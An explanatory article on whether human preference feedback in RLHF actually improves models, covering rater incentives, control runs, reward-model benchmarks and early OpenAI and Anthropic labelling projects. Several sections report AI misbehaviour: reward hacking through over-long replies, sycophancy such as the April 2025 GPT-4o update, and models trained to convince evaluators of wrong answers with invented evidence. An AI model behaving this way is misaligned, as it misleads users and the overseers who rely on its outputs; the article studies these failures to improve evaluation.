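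Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't yet tested the hypothesis or reported results from the audit. Their planned pilot compares three stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, to see whether the measurements are reliable. It can't test the effect of rater fatigue, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new answer pairs in Tulu's DPO stage. They acknowledge that even a clear difference between the stages would not show that rater strain caused it. A direct test needs records of individual raters' choices and working conditions over time, which AI companies have and outsiders don't. It also needs a reference judgement from outside the strained group, because new labels from the same raters would contain the same shift.

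### Paying raters to agree

Pay can lead raters to take the same shortcut even when they aren't tired. Suppose the shop pays a 20-cent bonus whenever a rater matches the majority of three colleagues. The colleagues are the hurried raters from earlier examples, who are wrong on 10% of the pairs where the longer answer is better and 70% of the pairs where the shorter one is. As before, the longer answer is better in three quarters of pairs.

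| Rater's strategy | Matches the majority | Chooses the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge like her hurried colleagues | 81% | 75% |
| Always choose the better answer | 78% | 100% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 92.5% | 75% |

A rater who never makes a mistake earns less than her hurried colleagues. Over 1,000 pairs, she would earn about $28 more in bonuses by always choosing the longer answer, and she wouldn't have to spend time reading the answers. If the shop stops giving work to whoever agrees least with the majority, it may remove its most accurate rater first.

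An agreement target makes raters' labels depend partly on how they expect each other to choose. If all the raters choose by length because they expect the others to, they agree on every pair without getting any more of them right. The labels also become worse for training, because length now predicts every one.

A bonus for agreement isn't always harmful. If the colleagues instead each make independent mistakes on 15% of pairs, their majority is right about 94% of the time, and the best way to match it is to find the better answer. The scheme fails when raters share a bias, or when a shortcut predicts the majority better than careful reading does. The shop could instead pay raters for matching an expert on hidden items, as long as those items include close pairs and some where the shorter answer wins.

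On matters of taste, paying raters for agreement can distort even honest and careful work. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the rhymed goldfish poem. A rater who prefers the looser one would match the majority of three others about 22% of the time if she reported her real choice, and 78% of the time if she claimed to prefer the rhymed poem. If everyone who prefers the looser poem reasons this way, the shop will record unanimous support for rhyme, and the labels will not show that 30% of raters preferred the other poem.

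## Testing whether the feedback improved the model

Even if the shop's raters pass every check on their labels, the shop won't know whether its model now writes better emails. To find out, it has to test what it trained with those labels, starting with the reward model.

### From the reward model to the finished model

The cheapest test measures how often the reward model ranks new pairs correctly. Suppose it matches 73% of fresh labels from the shop's raters, who also agree with each other on 73% of pairs. That agreement rate implies that about 16% of the labels are wrong, so even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of them. If the reward model matches a share $a$ of the labels and a share $e$ of them is wrong at random, its real accuracy is

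$$\frac{a-e}{1-2e}$$

This gives 84%, which makes the reward model as accurate as a single rater. A match rate well above 84% would suggest that the model had learned the raters' shared mistakes. The shop should therefore also test it on labels from experts who took no part in the training, including labels for close pairs.

Best-of-n selection tests the reward model on a harder task without reinforcement learning. The original model writes, say, 16 replies to each email, the reward model picks one, and experts compare it blind with another reply that the original model wrote separately. A reward model that ranked replies perfectly would win 16 times in 17, or 94% of the time, while one that picked at random would win about half the time.

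Next, judges compare replies from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which is which, on emails that were not in either version's training data. The judges should be people who supplied no training labels. If the training raters favoured long replies, they will favour the trained model's long replies too, and the win rate will reflect their bias. The comparison also needs enough emails, because with 400, a win rate of 55% is only just distinguishable from an even split.

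New judges may like length as much as the old ones did, so the shop should also look at the pairs in which both replies are about equally long. Suppose the trained model wins 59% of 400 comparisons, but 68% of the 200 in which its reply is much longer and 50% of the other 200. Its apparent improvement then comes from the longer replies. Those replies may still be better, since some customers need the extra detail. The shop could also ask both models for replies of at most 80 words and compare those.

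### A control run with shuffled labels

Even if the trained model beats the original, the raters' choices may not be the cause. Preference training also exposes the model to thousands of the shop's emails and replies, and the training algorithm may strengthen habits the model already had. To separate these effects, the shop can repeat the run with the same emails, replies and settings, but pick the winner of each training pair by coin flip. Any improvement this second model shows over the original can't have come from the raters' judgement.

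A second control could label the longer reply as the winner every time. With 1,000 comparisons per run, about half of them between replies of similar length, the results might look like this:

| Labels used in training | Win rate against the original model | Win rate at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| The raters' own | 64% | 58% |
| Coin flips | 53% | 50% |
| Longer reply always wins | 60% | 50% |

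Without the controls, the shop would credit its raters with the whole 64% win rate. A rule that needs no raters reaches 60%, so the shop could have achieved most of that win rate without them. The eight-point gap at similar length is better evidence that the raters contributed something, and it is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The shop should also repeat the coin-flip run with several shuffles, because a reward model trained on random labels still learns some arbitrary preference, which may help or hurt by chance.

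Gao and colleagues trained a model on labels with a 50% error rate, in effect a control with random labels. The model became slightly worse, though other models and training methods might respond differently.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

A well-known experiment outside human feedback shows that a gain can mislead when there is no control. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores an answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

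| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A researcher who had tested only the coin-flip reward, without knowing it was random, would have concluded that it worked. But the result depended on the model and the test. Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse under rewards unrelated to correctness. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, Qwen's scores changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points under the weaker rewards, and correct rewards were clearly better.

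Shao and colleagues traced part of Qwen's gain to its tendency to reason in Python code, which it can't run. It solved 60.9% of problems when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have added only about 8 points, so the increase in code use alone can't account for the whole 21.4-point gain.

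The paper's February 2026 revision attributes the habit's growth to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word that the model uses 2% of the time can rise only to 2.4%. For a word it uses 85% of the time, the maximum would be 102%, so clipping doesn't restrict its rise. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most.

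Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the gains but argues that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. On a test Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also found that the prompt format lowered Qwen's starting score, so some of the improvement may be recovery from a bad format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the baselines in the original paper and similar ones, and argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without it.

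*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that neither clipping nor contamination is the main cause, because the clipping effect is too small and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a variant of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when it was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of text, as long as they came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for a memorisation mechanism inside the models, but it counts any question that a model gets wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what the paper is meant to show. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, considers the cause still open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

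None of these experiments trained a model on human preferences. Rewarding each new answer by coin flip also differs from using a reward model trained on shuffled labels, which gives the same answer the same arbitrary score every time. The experiments therefore don't show that random preference labels would improve a chatbot. The need for a control still applies to preference training, and the version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the 2026 ICML conference recommends that researchers include one and test more than one family of models.

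### Does an accurate reward model produce a better language model?

If reward-model accuracy predicted the final result well, a developer could skip most of the expensive comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test of this in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. On most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good answer from four. The researchers scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.87.

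The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same starting model with reinforcement learning. The starting model averaged 54.1 on their tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced models about as good as the DPO version. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because their developers had built them from a different base model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but doesn't guarantee it.

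Other teams report that the choice of benchmark matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares an existing multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, with its own, CARE, also on 17 reward models. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons, and proposes a score that covers both the reasons and the verdict. Squaring each measure's correlation with the results gives the share of the variation in results that it accounts for.

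| Measure of the reward model | Result it should predict | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | 76% |
| M-RewardBench | Model after RLHF | Under 10% |
| CARE | Model after RLHF | Over 60% |
| Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 | Model after RLHF | 13% |
| *R-Align*'s score on HelpSteer3 | Model after RLHF | 90% |

The figure for correct verdicts is low partly because the reward models all scored between 73% and 76%, which left little difference to correlate. The high figures for CARE and *R-Align* come from the teams that designed those measures, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise claims that its own benchmark predicts results better than others. These teams also chose the tests of the final model, so a developer with different aims can't assume that the same measure will work.

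*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why even perfect accuracy may not be enough. Reinforcement learning relies on differences between the scores of the language model's own answers. If its goldfish poems score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, training only weakly favors the best one and proceeds very slowly, even though the order is right. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because it measures only the order.

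To test the idea, the researchers treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained other reward models on its choices. Some learned from pairs of responses written by Pythia, the 2.8-billion-parameter language model the researchers were going to train, and others learned from an existing dataset. The researchers also made a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were very close together.

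| Reward model | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on the dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect order, scores close together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the true gain correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own answers. These correlations come from very few reward models, including the one that Razin and colleagues had deliberately weakened, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy does harm. In the same experiments, reward models that did well on the dataset but poorly on the language model's own answers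 were ineffective at training it, which supports Lambert's advice to collect comparisons of the current model's answers.

These results suggest that careful labelling is not enough. Even if raters ranked every answer correctly, the project could still fail because the reward model was trained from the wrong base model or gave the answers nearly equal scores.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

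Reinforcement learning pushes the language model away from the kind of answers that the reward model learned from. Suppose the shop's raters compared replies of 50 to 100 words, and the longer ones were usually better. The reward model learns to give one point per 50 words. In reality, a reply of $w$ words is worth

$$\frac{w}{50} - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w}{100}\right)^2$$

because customers eventually tire of reading. The difference is modest within the range that the raters saw, but it grows quickly outside it.

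| Words in the reply | Reward-model score | Actual quality | Win rate against a 50-word reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0 | 75% |
| 300 | 6 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 400 | 8 | 0 | 29% |

This is over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. The developer's training chart rises steadily from the first row to the last, but the replies improve only up to 200 words and then get worse. The raters may have labelled every pair correctly, because the reward model's error is in scoring replies they never saw.

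The penalty for drift slows the process, and stopping early limits it, but neither shows when the model's quality peaks. To find the peak, the team needs blind comparisons at several points in training and fresh labels on the longer replies that the model has begun to write. Razin and colleagues found that training on a learned reward model sometimes improved true quality faster at first than training on the true reward, but the gains levelled off sooner and could then reverse. Malik and colleagues report the best version from each run, which is sensible in practice but doesn't show how much worse the model would have become with further training.

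### How a shared liking becomes a habit

Raters tend to like several qualities in an answer, including length and agreement with the user. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model pursues approval, for example by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge it instead of improving its answers.

Even if no rater makes a serious mistake, a slight preference for answers that agree with the user can make a model agree much more often. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equal, 55% of raters pick the one that agrees with the user. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement then raises an answer's reward by 0.20. If the model originally agreed in 10% of its answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, training to the theoretical optimum would make it agree in 45%.

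The habit can also spread beyond the cases that raters judged. If the labels reward praise for an average goldfish poem, the reward model may learn to score praise highly in general, and the language model may then praise a customer's plan to stop taking prescribed medicine. A preference for longer answers can spread in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on readers' upvotes from the question site Stack Exchange wrote longer but worse answers.

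A blind comparison may miss sycophancy because the judges like it too. A direct test is to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. The shop could ask its assistant how long the refund period is, then ask again as a customer who insists it is 90 days when it is really 30. If the assistant gives the right answer only to the first question, it is deferring to the customer.

### Wrong answers that convince people

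Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could make a model more convincing without making it more correct. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The models had about 7 billion parameters each. People judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

The 35 people who evaluated answers to the story questions had three minutes per answer, and the ten student programmers had ten minutes per program. Both groups practised first and earned more for correct judgements. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

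| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. After RLHF, the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tried. The evaluators put in as much effort as before, spending the full three minutes on story answers from both before and after RLHF, and slightly more time on the programs written after RLHF than on the earlier ones.

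Later work has weakened the common claim that this study proves ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have known the right answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good. Their longer post, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, reports that the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model that could read them, the reward and the share of correct answers rose together.

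Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In a reply included in the post, the original team argues that training software commonly cuts text and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. They are right about raters' time, since Google's contractors sometimes had three minutes per answer. But the model wasn't given the story either, so it could learn little except how to argue. The human results still show that approval can rise without correctness, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens when a project gives the model and the reward model the information they need.

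The experiment also doesn't test Human Science's three conditions, since general chatbot users supplied one set of labels and the programming reward used no raters. But it does point to a risk in outcome tests. If the judges have the same limits as the reward, the approval rate can rise because the model has become more persuasive. For the shop, experts with enough time should therefore check at least a sample of the factual answers.

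### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a product involved ChatGPT, and OpenAI published two accounts of it. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. It appeared on 29 April 2025, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added more detail on 2 May.

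OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the model more sycophantic because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

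The weights are not public, but a hypothetical example shows why they matter. If the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.5 points and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.3, the answer loses 0.42 points overall when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. When the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, it gains 0.06 points, so training starts to encourage flattery.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No evaluation measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

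The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the figures look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In the first account, it also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

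OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a run without the thumbs signal, so the cause it gives remains a best guess. The failure in testing is clearer. The A/B test relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so its judges were much like the people whose feedback had helped train the model. If users liked being agreed with, agreement would raise both the reward and the test results. Wen and colleagues warn that developers' spot checks can be fooled too, but here they gave the only sign of trouble before release.

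This was a formality in that the feedback measured something other than the intended quality. The thumbs ratings carried information that OpenAI used, but they moved the model towards answers that pleased people in the moment. Human Science could reply that millions of untrained users had no shared criteria and no calibration. However, OpenAI did have a written rule in its model specification, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The update passed because none of OpenAI's tests checked whether the model followed that rule.

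## What projects with strict and loose control achieved

Most developers publish too little about their labelling for outsiders to compare strict projects with loose ones. Four papers from OpenAI and Anthropic, written between 2019 and 2022, are exceptions. Their models are long out of date, but two of the papers cover the same task at the same company, before and after it tightened its control of raters.

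### Summaries that won by copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters picked the best of four summaries, and the team collected up to 60,000 of these choices for each kind of text.

The project had quality checks. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, collected items on which several trusted raters agreed, mixed these into freelancers' work as gold items, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The researchers added about 100 worked examples. But the written criteria were only a few lines long and didn't mention copying. They described a good summary as useful, accurate and understandable on its own, and a bad one as including information that wasn't in the text.

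Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters liked copying so much that they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text, used as a baseline, to the model's summaries.

Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the trained model and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 6 of each before training. The labels had therefore moved the model towards accuracy, which was one of the written criteria. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy, and concluded that the raters had judged a different kind of quality from the one the researchers wanted.

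In another task, raters picked the most cheerful of four continuations of a story. Comparing the two tasks suggests what went wrong with the summaries.

| Share of items on which both chose the same text | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A rater and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, where a table lists 38% and 46% as the agreement between pairs of raters. The main text reports them as the agreement between researchers and raters, and Kaufmann and colleagues repeat this.

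If raters' mistakes are random and researchers make fewer of them, a rater should agree with a researcher more often than with another rater. That happened with the cheerful continuations. With the summaries, raters agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as they would if they relied on the same shortcut. This difference could be chance, given the wide margins of error, but it is consistent with the copying.

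The feedback on cheerful continuations worked well despite the low agreement, so raters who often disagree can evidently still teach a model a simple quality. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time, and 20,000 comparisons gave no clear further gain. The judges came from the same supplier as the training raters, but cheerfulness is easy to see, so there was less room for the model to win their preference through a shortcut.

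The way the team collected labels also weakened the checks on summaries. Raters judged the newest version of the model while it was still training, so by the time the system identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have been trained on that rater's labels. The gold items came from the original model, so they stood out more as the new model's style changed. Ziegler and colleagues had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but raters could fool the filter with simple strategies when most scores were around 7 or 8.

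One accident shows that clear instructions and raters who follow them aren't enough. Researchers told raters to reject sexually explicit continuations, and the labels correctly reflected this. But a programming error then reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep, and the model learned to write only explicit text, whatever the story was about.

### Closer supervision in 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to the Reddit posts and supervised raters much more closely. They hired people through the freelancing website Upwork and two labelling firms, and paid them by the hour. New raters went through paid training in which, for some pairs, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

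The instructions now listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. About 10 to 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, so the team could show raters where they disagreed with others. Researchers held office hours and video calls, occasionally labelled items themselves, and dismissed the weakest raters. In most batches, they repeated one type of comparison to check whether raters' standards were drifting, and found little change.

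The 2019 raters chose from four summaries and the 2020 raters from two, so their raw agreement rates aren't comparable. Correcting them for chance, as kappa does, puts them on the same scale.

| Agreement beyond chance on Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| A rater and a researcher | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The 2020 figure for agreement between two raters covers all the training data, while the other two figures cover only summaries from one model. Researchers agreed with each other about as often in both years, so the task probably hadn't become easier. The large rise in agreement between raters and researchers is therefore good evidence that the new procedures worked, at least in teaching raters what the researchers wanted.

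The model improved too. Raters preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for length. The figure in 2019 was 96%, but the judges then had rewarded copying. The new model copied slightly less from the posts than a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

Closer supervision didn't remove every bias. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 63% to 66% of the time.

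### What else changed between 2019 and 2020

Better raters can't take all the credit, because the team changed much more than its supervision:

- The largest model that it trained with feedback had 6.7 billion parameters instead of 774 million.
- Training started from a model that had already learned from human-written summaries.
- Raters worked through large batches between training runs, instead of judging a model that was still changing.
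- The team excluded some Reddit posts and used human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words).
- It separated the language model from the network that estimates future reward during training, which improved results in a direct comparison.

Training the model on human summaries first could alone explain why the copying stopped. In 2019, the team had also trained a model this way before applying feedback from the same loosely supervised raters, and it copied whole sentences from Reddit posts only 6% of the time. But only 11 of 30 of its summaries were accurate, and raters preferred the copying model's summaries 80% of the time.

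The reward model's size also affected its accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of labels raised it by about 1.1 points. The increase from 774 million parameters in 2019 to 6.7 billion in 2020 is roughly three doublings. At those rates, it would add between five and six points, as much as having about 30 times as many labels. Nobody trained the 2020 model on labels from the 2019 raters, so the contribution of better supervision remains unknown.

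### When stricter filtering hurt

Stiennon and colleagues also tried to improve their data by removing doubtful labels, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that raters were unsure of were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the raters who agreed least with others didn't help either.

Random error can explain this. Suppose half of a project's labels come from raters who are wrong 15% of the time and half from raters who are wrong 25% of the time. Dropping the less accurate half would lose almost a third of the information in the data. Dropping it would help only if those raters were wrong more than about 35% of the time.

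Gao and colleagues got better results after dropping close pairs, but they could identify those pairs from the true scores. Stiennon and colleagues had only raters' stated confidence and agreement. Their raters had also passed a test, so their finding doesn't apply to a workforce that includes people who click at random.

### InstructGPT's screened raters

Ouyang and colleagues used a similar approach for InstructGPT two years later, on a much wider range of requests. They screened candidate raters on how well they matched the researchers in flagging sensitive text and in ranking answers, how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. The usual cut-offs were 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7, but the final choice was subjective.

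The instructions for the final evaluation were also far more detailed than those of 2019. They ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, but a rater could prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. In a voluntary survey, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. Yet the raters who supplied the training labels agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

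The project also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without the screening test, and used them only as judges. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did, and strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. Screening therefore probably wasn't responsible for the level of agreement. It may still have served its main purpose of finding people who notice harmful content, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a model on labels from unscreened raters.

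The second group does help show whether the model had merely learned its own raters' habits. To test this further, Ouyang and colleagues divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the preferences of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Most of what they learned therefore applied to other raters, although this test would not detect a bias shared by all five groups.

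The 85% win rate over GPT-3 also overstates the effect of the preference labels. InstructGPT had first learned from answers written by people, and GPT-3's prompt contained no examples showing it what to do. InstructGPT's win rate was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included such examples.

### Anthropic's loosely defined assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic chose looser criteria for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and many opinions would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with more checks. Raters chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The project produced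 HH-RLHF, the dataset that later researchers used in many of the experiments on label error.

The project didn't select raters by how often they agreed with others. The researchers later labelled about 320 pairs themselves and agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. They suspected that this sample was harder than the rest of the data.

Raters still preferred the trained models to the starting model. They also preferred the best model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this comparison.

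Raters from the same workforce made those judgements, but the project also made progress on other tests. On comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic had written earlier, the reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people tested in other work. The larger trained assistants also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

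This project is the clearest counterexample to Human Science's claim, because its feedback was plainly more than a formality even though the criteria were loose and the raters uncalibrated. However, it had some controls, which may explain why it worked.

The first was its choice of workers. Bai and colleagues began with people in the United States who held a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them supplied about 80% of the early data. The team read the workers' conversations and kept the workers who wrote well and explored varied subjects, expecting them to judge answers well too. It also banned a few who did very poor work. Spot checks had found considerably lower quality among Mechanical Turk workers in general, though the team never studied this systematically. A small group of capable, regular raters may need less calibration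 than a large and changing one.

The project also collected about 162,000 comparisons, excluding those with the weakest stated preference. If random mistakes by both raters and researchers explain the 63% agreement, those labels carried about as much information as 42,000 perfect ones. The largest reward model matched the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as expected if many of the raters' mistakes were random and training averaged them out.

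The last control was to renew the data regularly. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues trained new models roughly every week and had raters compare the new models' answers. To test whether this helped, they trained two models with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One learned only from comparisons of the earliest model's answers, and the other from an even mixture of early, intermediate and recent answers. Raters clearly preferred the second model. The raters had probably improved over the project, which may explain part of the difference, but the experiment suggests that the choice of answers to label can matter even when the number of labels stays the same.

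About 65% of the time, raters in the 2019 project preferred a model trained on continuously updated comparisons to one trained only on the original model's answers. But continuous collection left too little time to catch bad labels. Collecting comparisons in batches, as in the 2020 project and Anthropic's weekly rounds, leaves more time for checks while keeping the answers fairly recent.

### Where the loose criteria failed

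Anthropic's assistant did worst on honesty, where raters most needed guidance. Bai and colleagues told raters that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts, and raters often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. The reward model had a similar weakness. In its three most confident mistakes on Anthropic's own comparisons, it scored a sophisticated but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

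The instructions for harmful conversations caused a different problem. Raters had to choose the more harmful answer, so the model learned from their labels what to avoid but not how to respond well to a dangerous request. Earlier versions of the assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More careful raters would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the instructions. Bai and colleagues partly solved it by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and advised others to have raters choose the better answer instead.

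The table compares the four projects on the same points. Their results can't be used to rank the methods because each project used a different model, task or opponent.

| | Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A few lines and about 100 examples | Six qualities in rough order | Definitions and rules for conflicts | Mostly left to raters |
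| Selection and training | Removal of freelancers who did badly on gold items | Paid training with feedback, then a threshold | Four-part screening, then training | Quality of raters' own writing |
| Agreement | 38% with researchers, choosing among four | 77% with researchers | 73% between raters | 63% with researchers |
| Checks during the work | Gold items, some items rated five times | Shared items, researchers' labels, test for drift | Few details published | Spot checks of conversations |
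| Result | Beat human summaries 96% of the time, mostly by copying | Beat human summaries about 70% of the time | Beat GPT-3 85% of the time | Beat its starting model, and professional writers 57% of the time |

The project with the loosest criteria still produced a useful assistant. The project with the most misleading result had gold items, but these can't correct a misunderstanding of the standard when the trusted raters share it.

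### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's two preference datasets show how a project can raise its agreement figures without necessarily making raters more accurate. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 people in the United States took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers, then scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used about 1,000 people, supplied by Scale AI. Up to five people scored each answer, but NVIDIA kept only the three scores closest to each other.

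Raters' agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA worked to improve it. These scores are a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes disagreement by the square of the gap between two ratings, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

Selecting the closest scores would raise this figure even if the raters were guessing. Suppose five people each flip a coin to choose between two answers. At least three must choose the same answer. If the project keeps only three matching choices, its published labels will always agree, although they contain no information about which answer is better. The effect is weaker with five possible scores.

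Selecting scores this way can still improve the labels if the raters are competent. When raters choose between two answers, it amounts to a majority vote of five, which removes much of the random error. But to know how reliable the raters are, a developer needs to measure their agreement before dropping any scores, or test the final labels against a separate reference.

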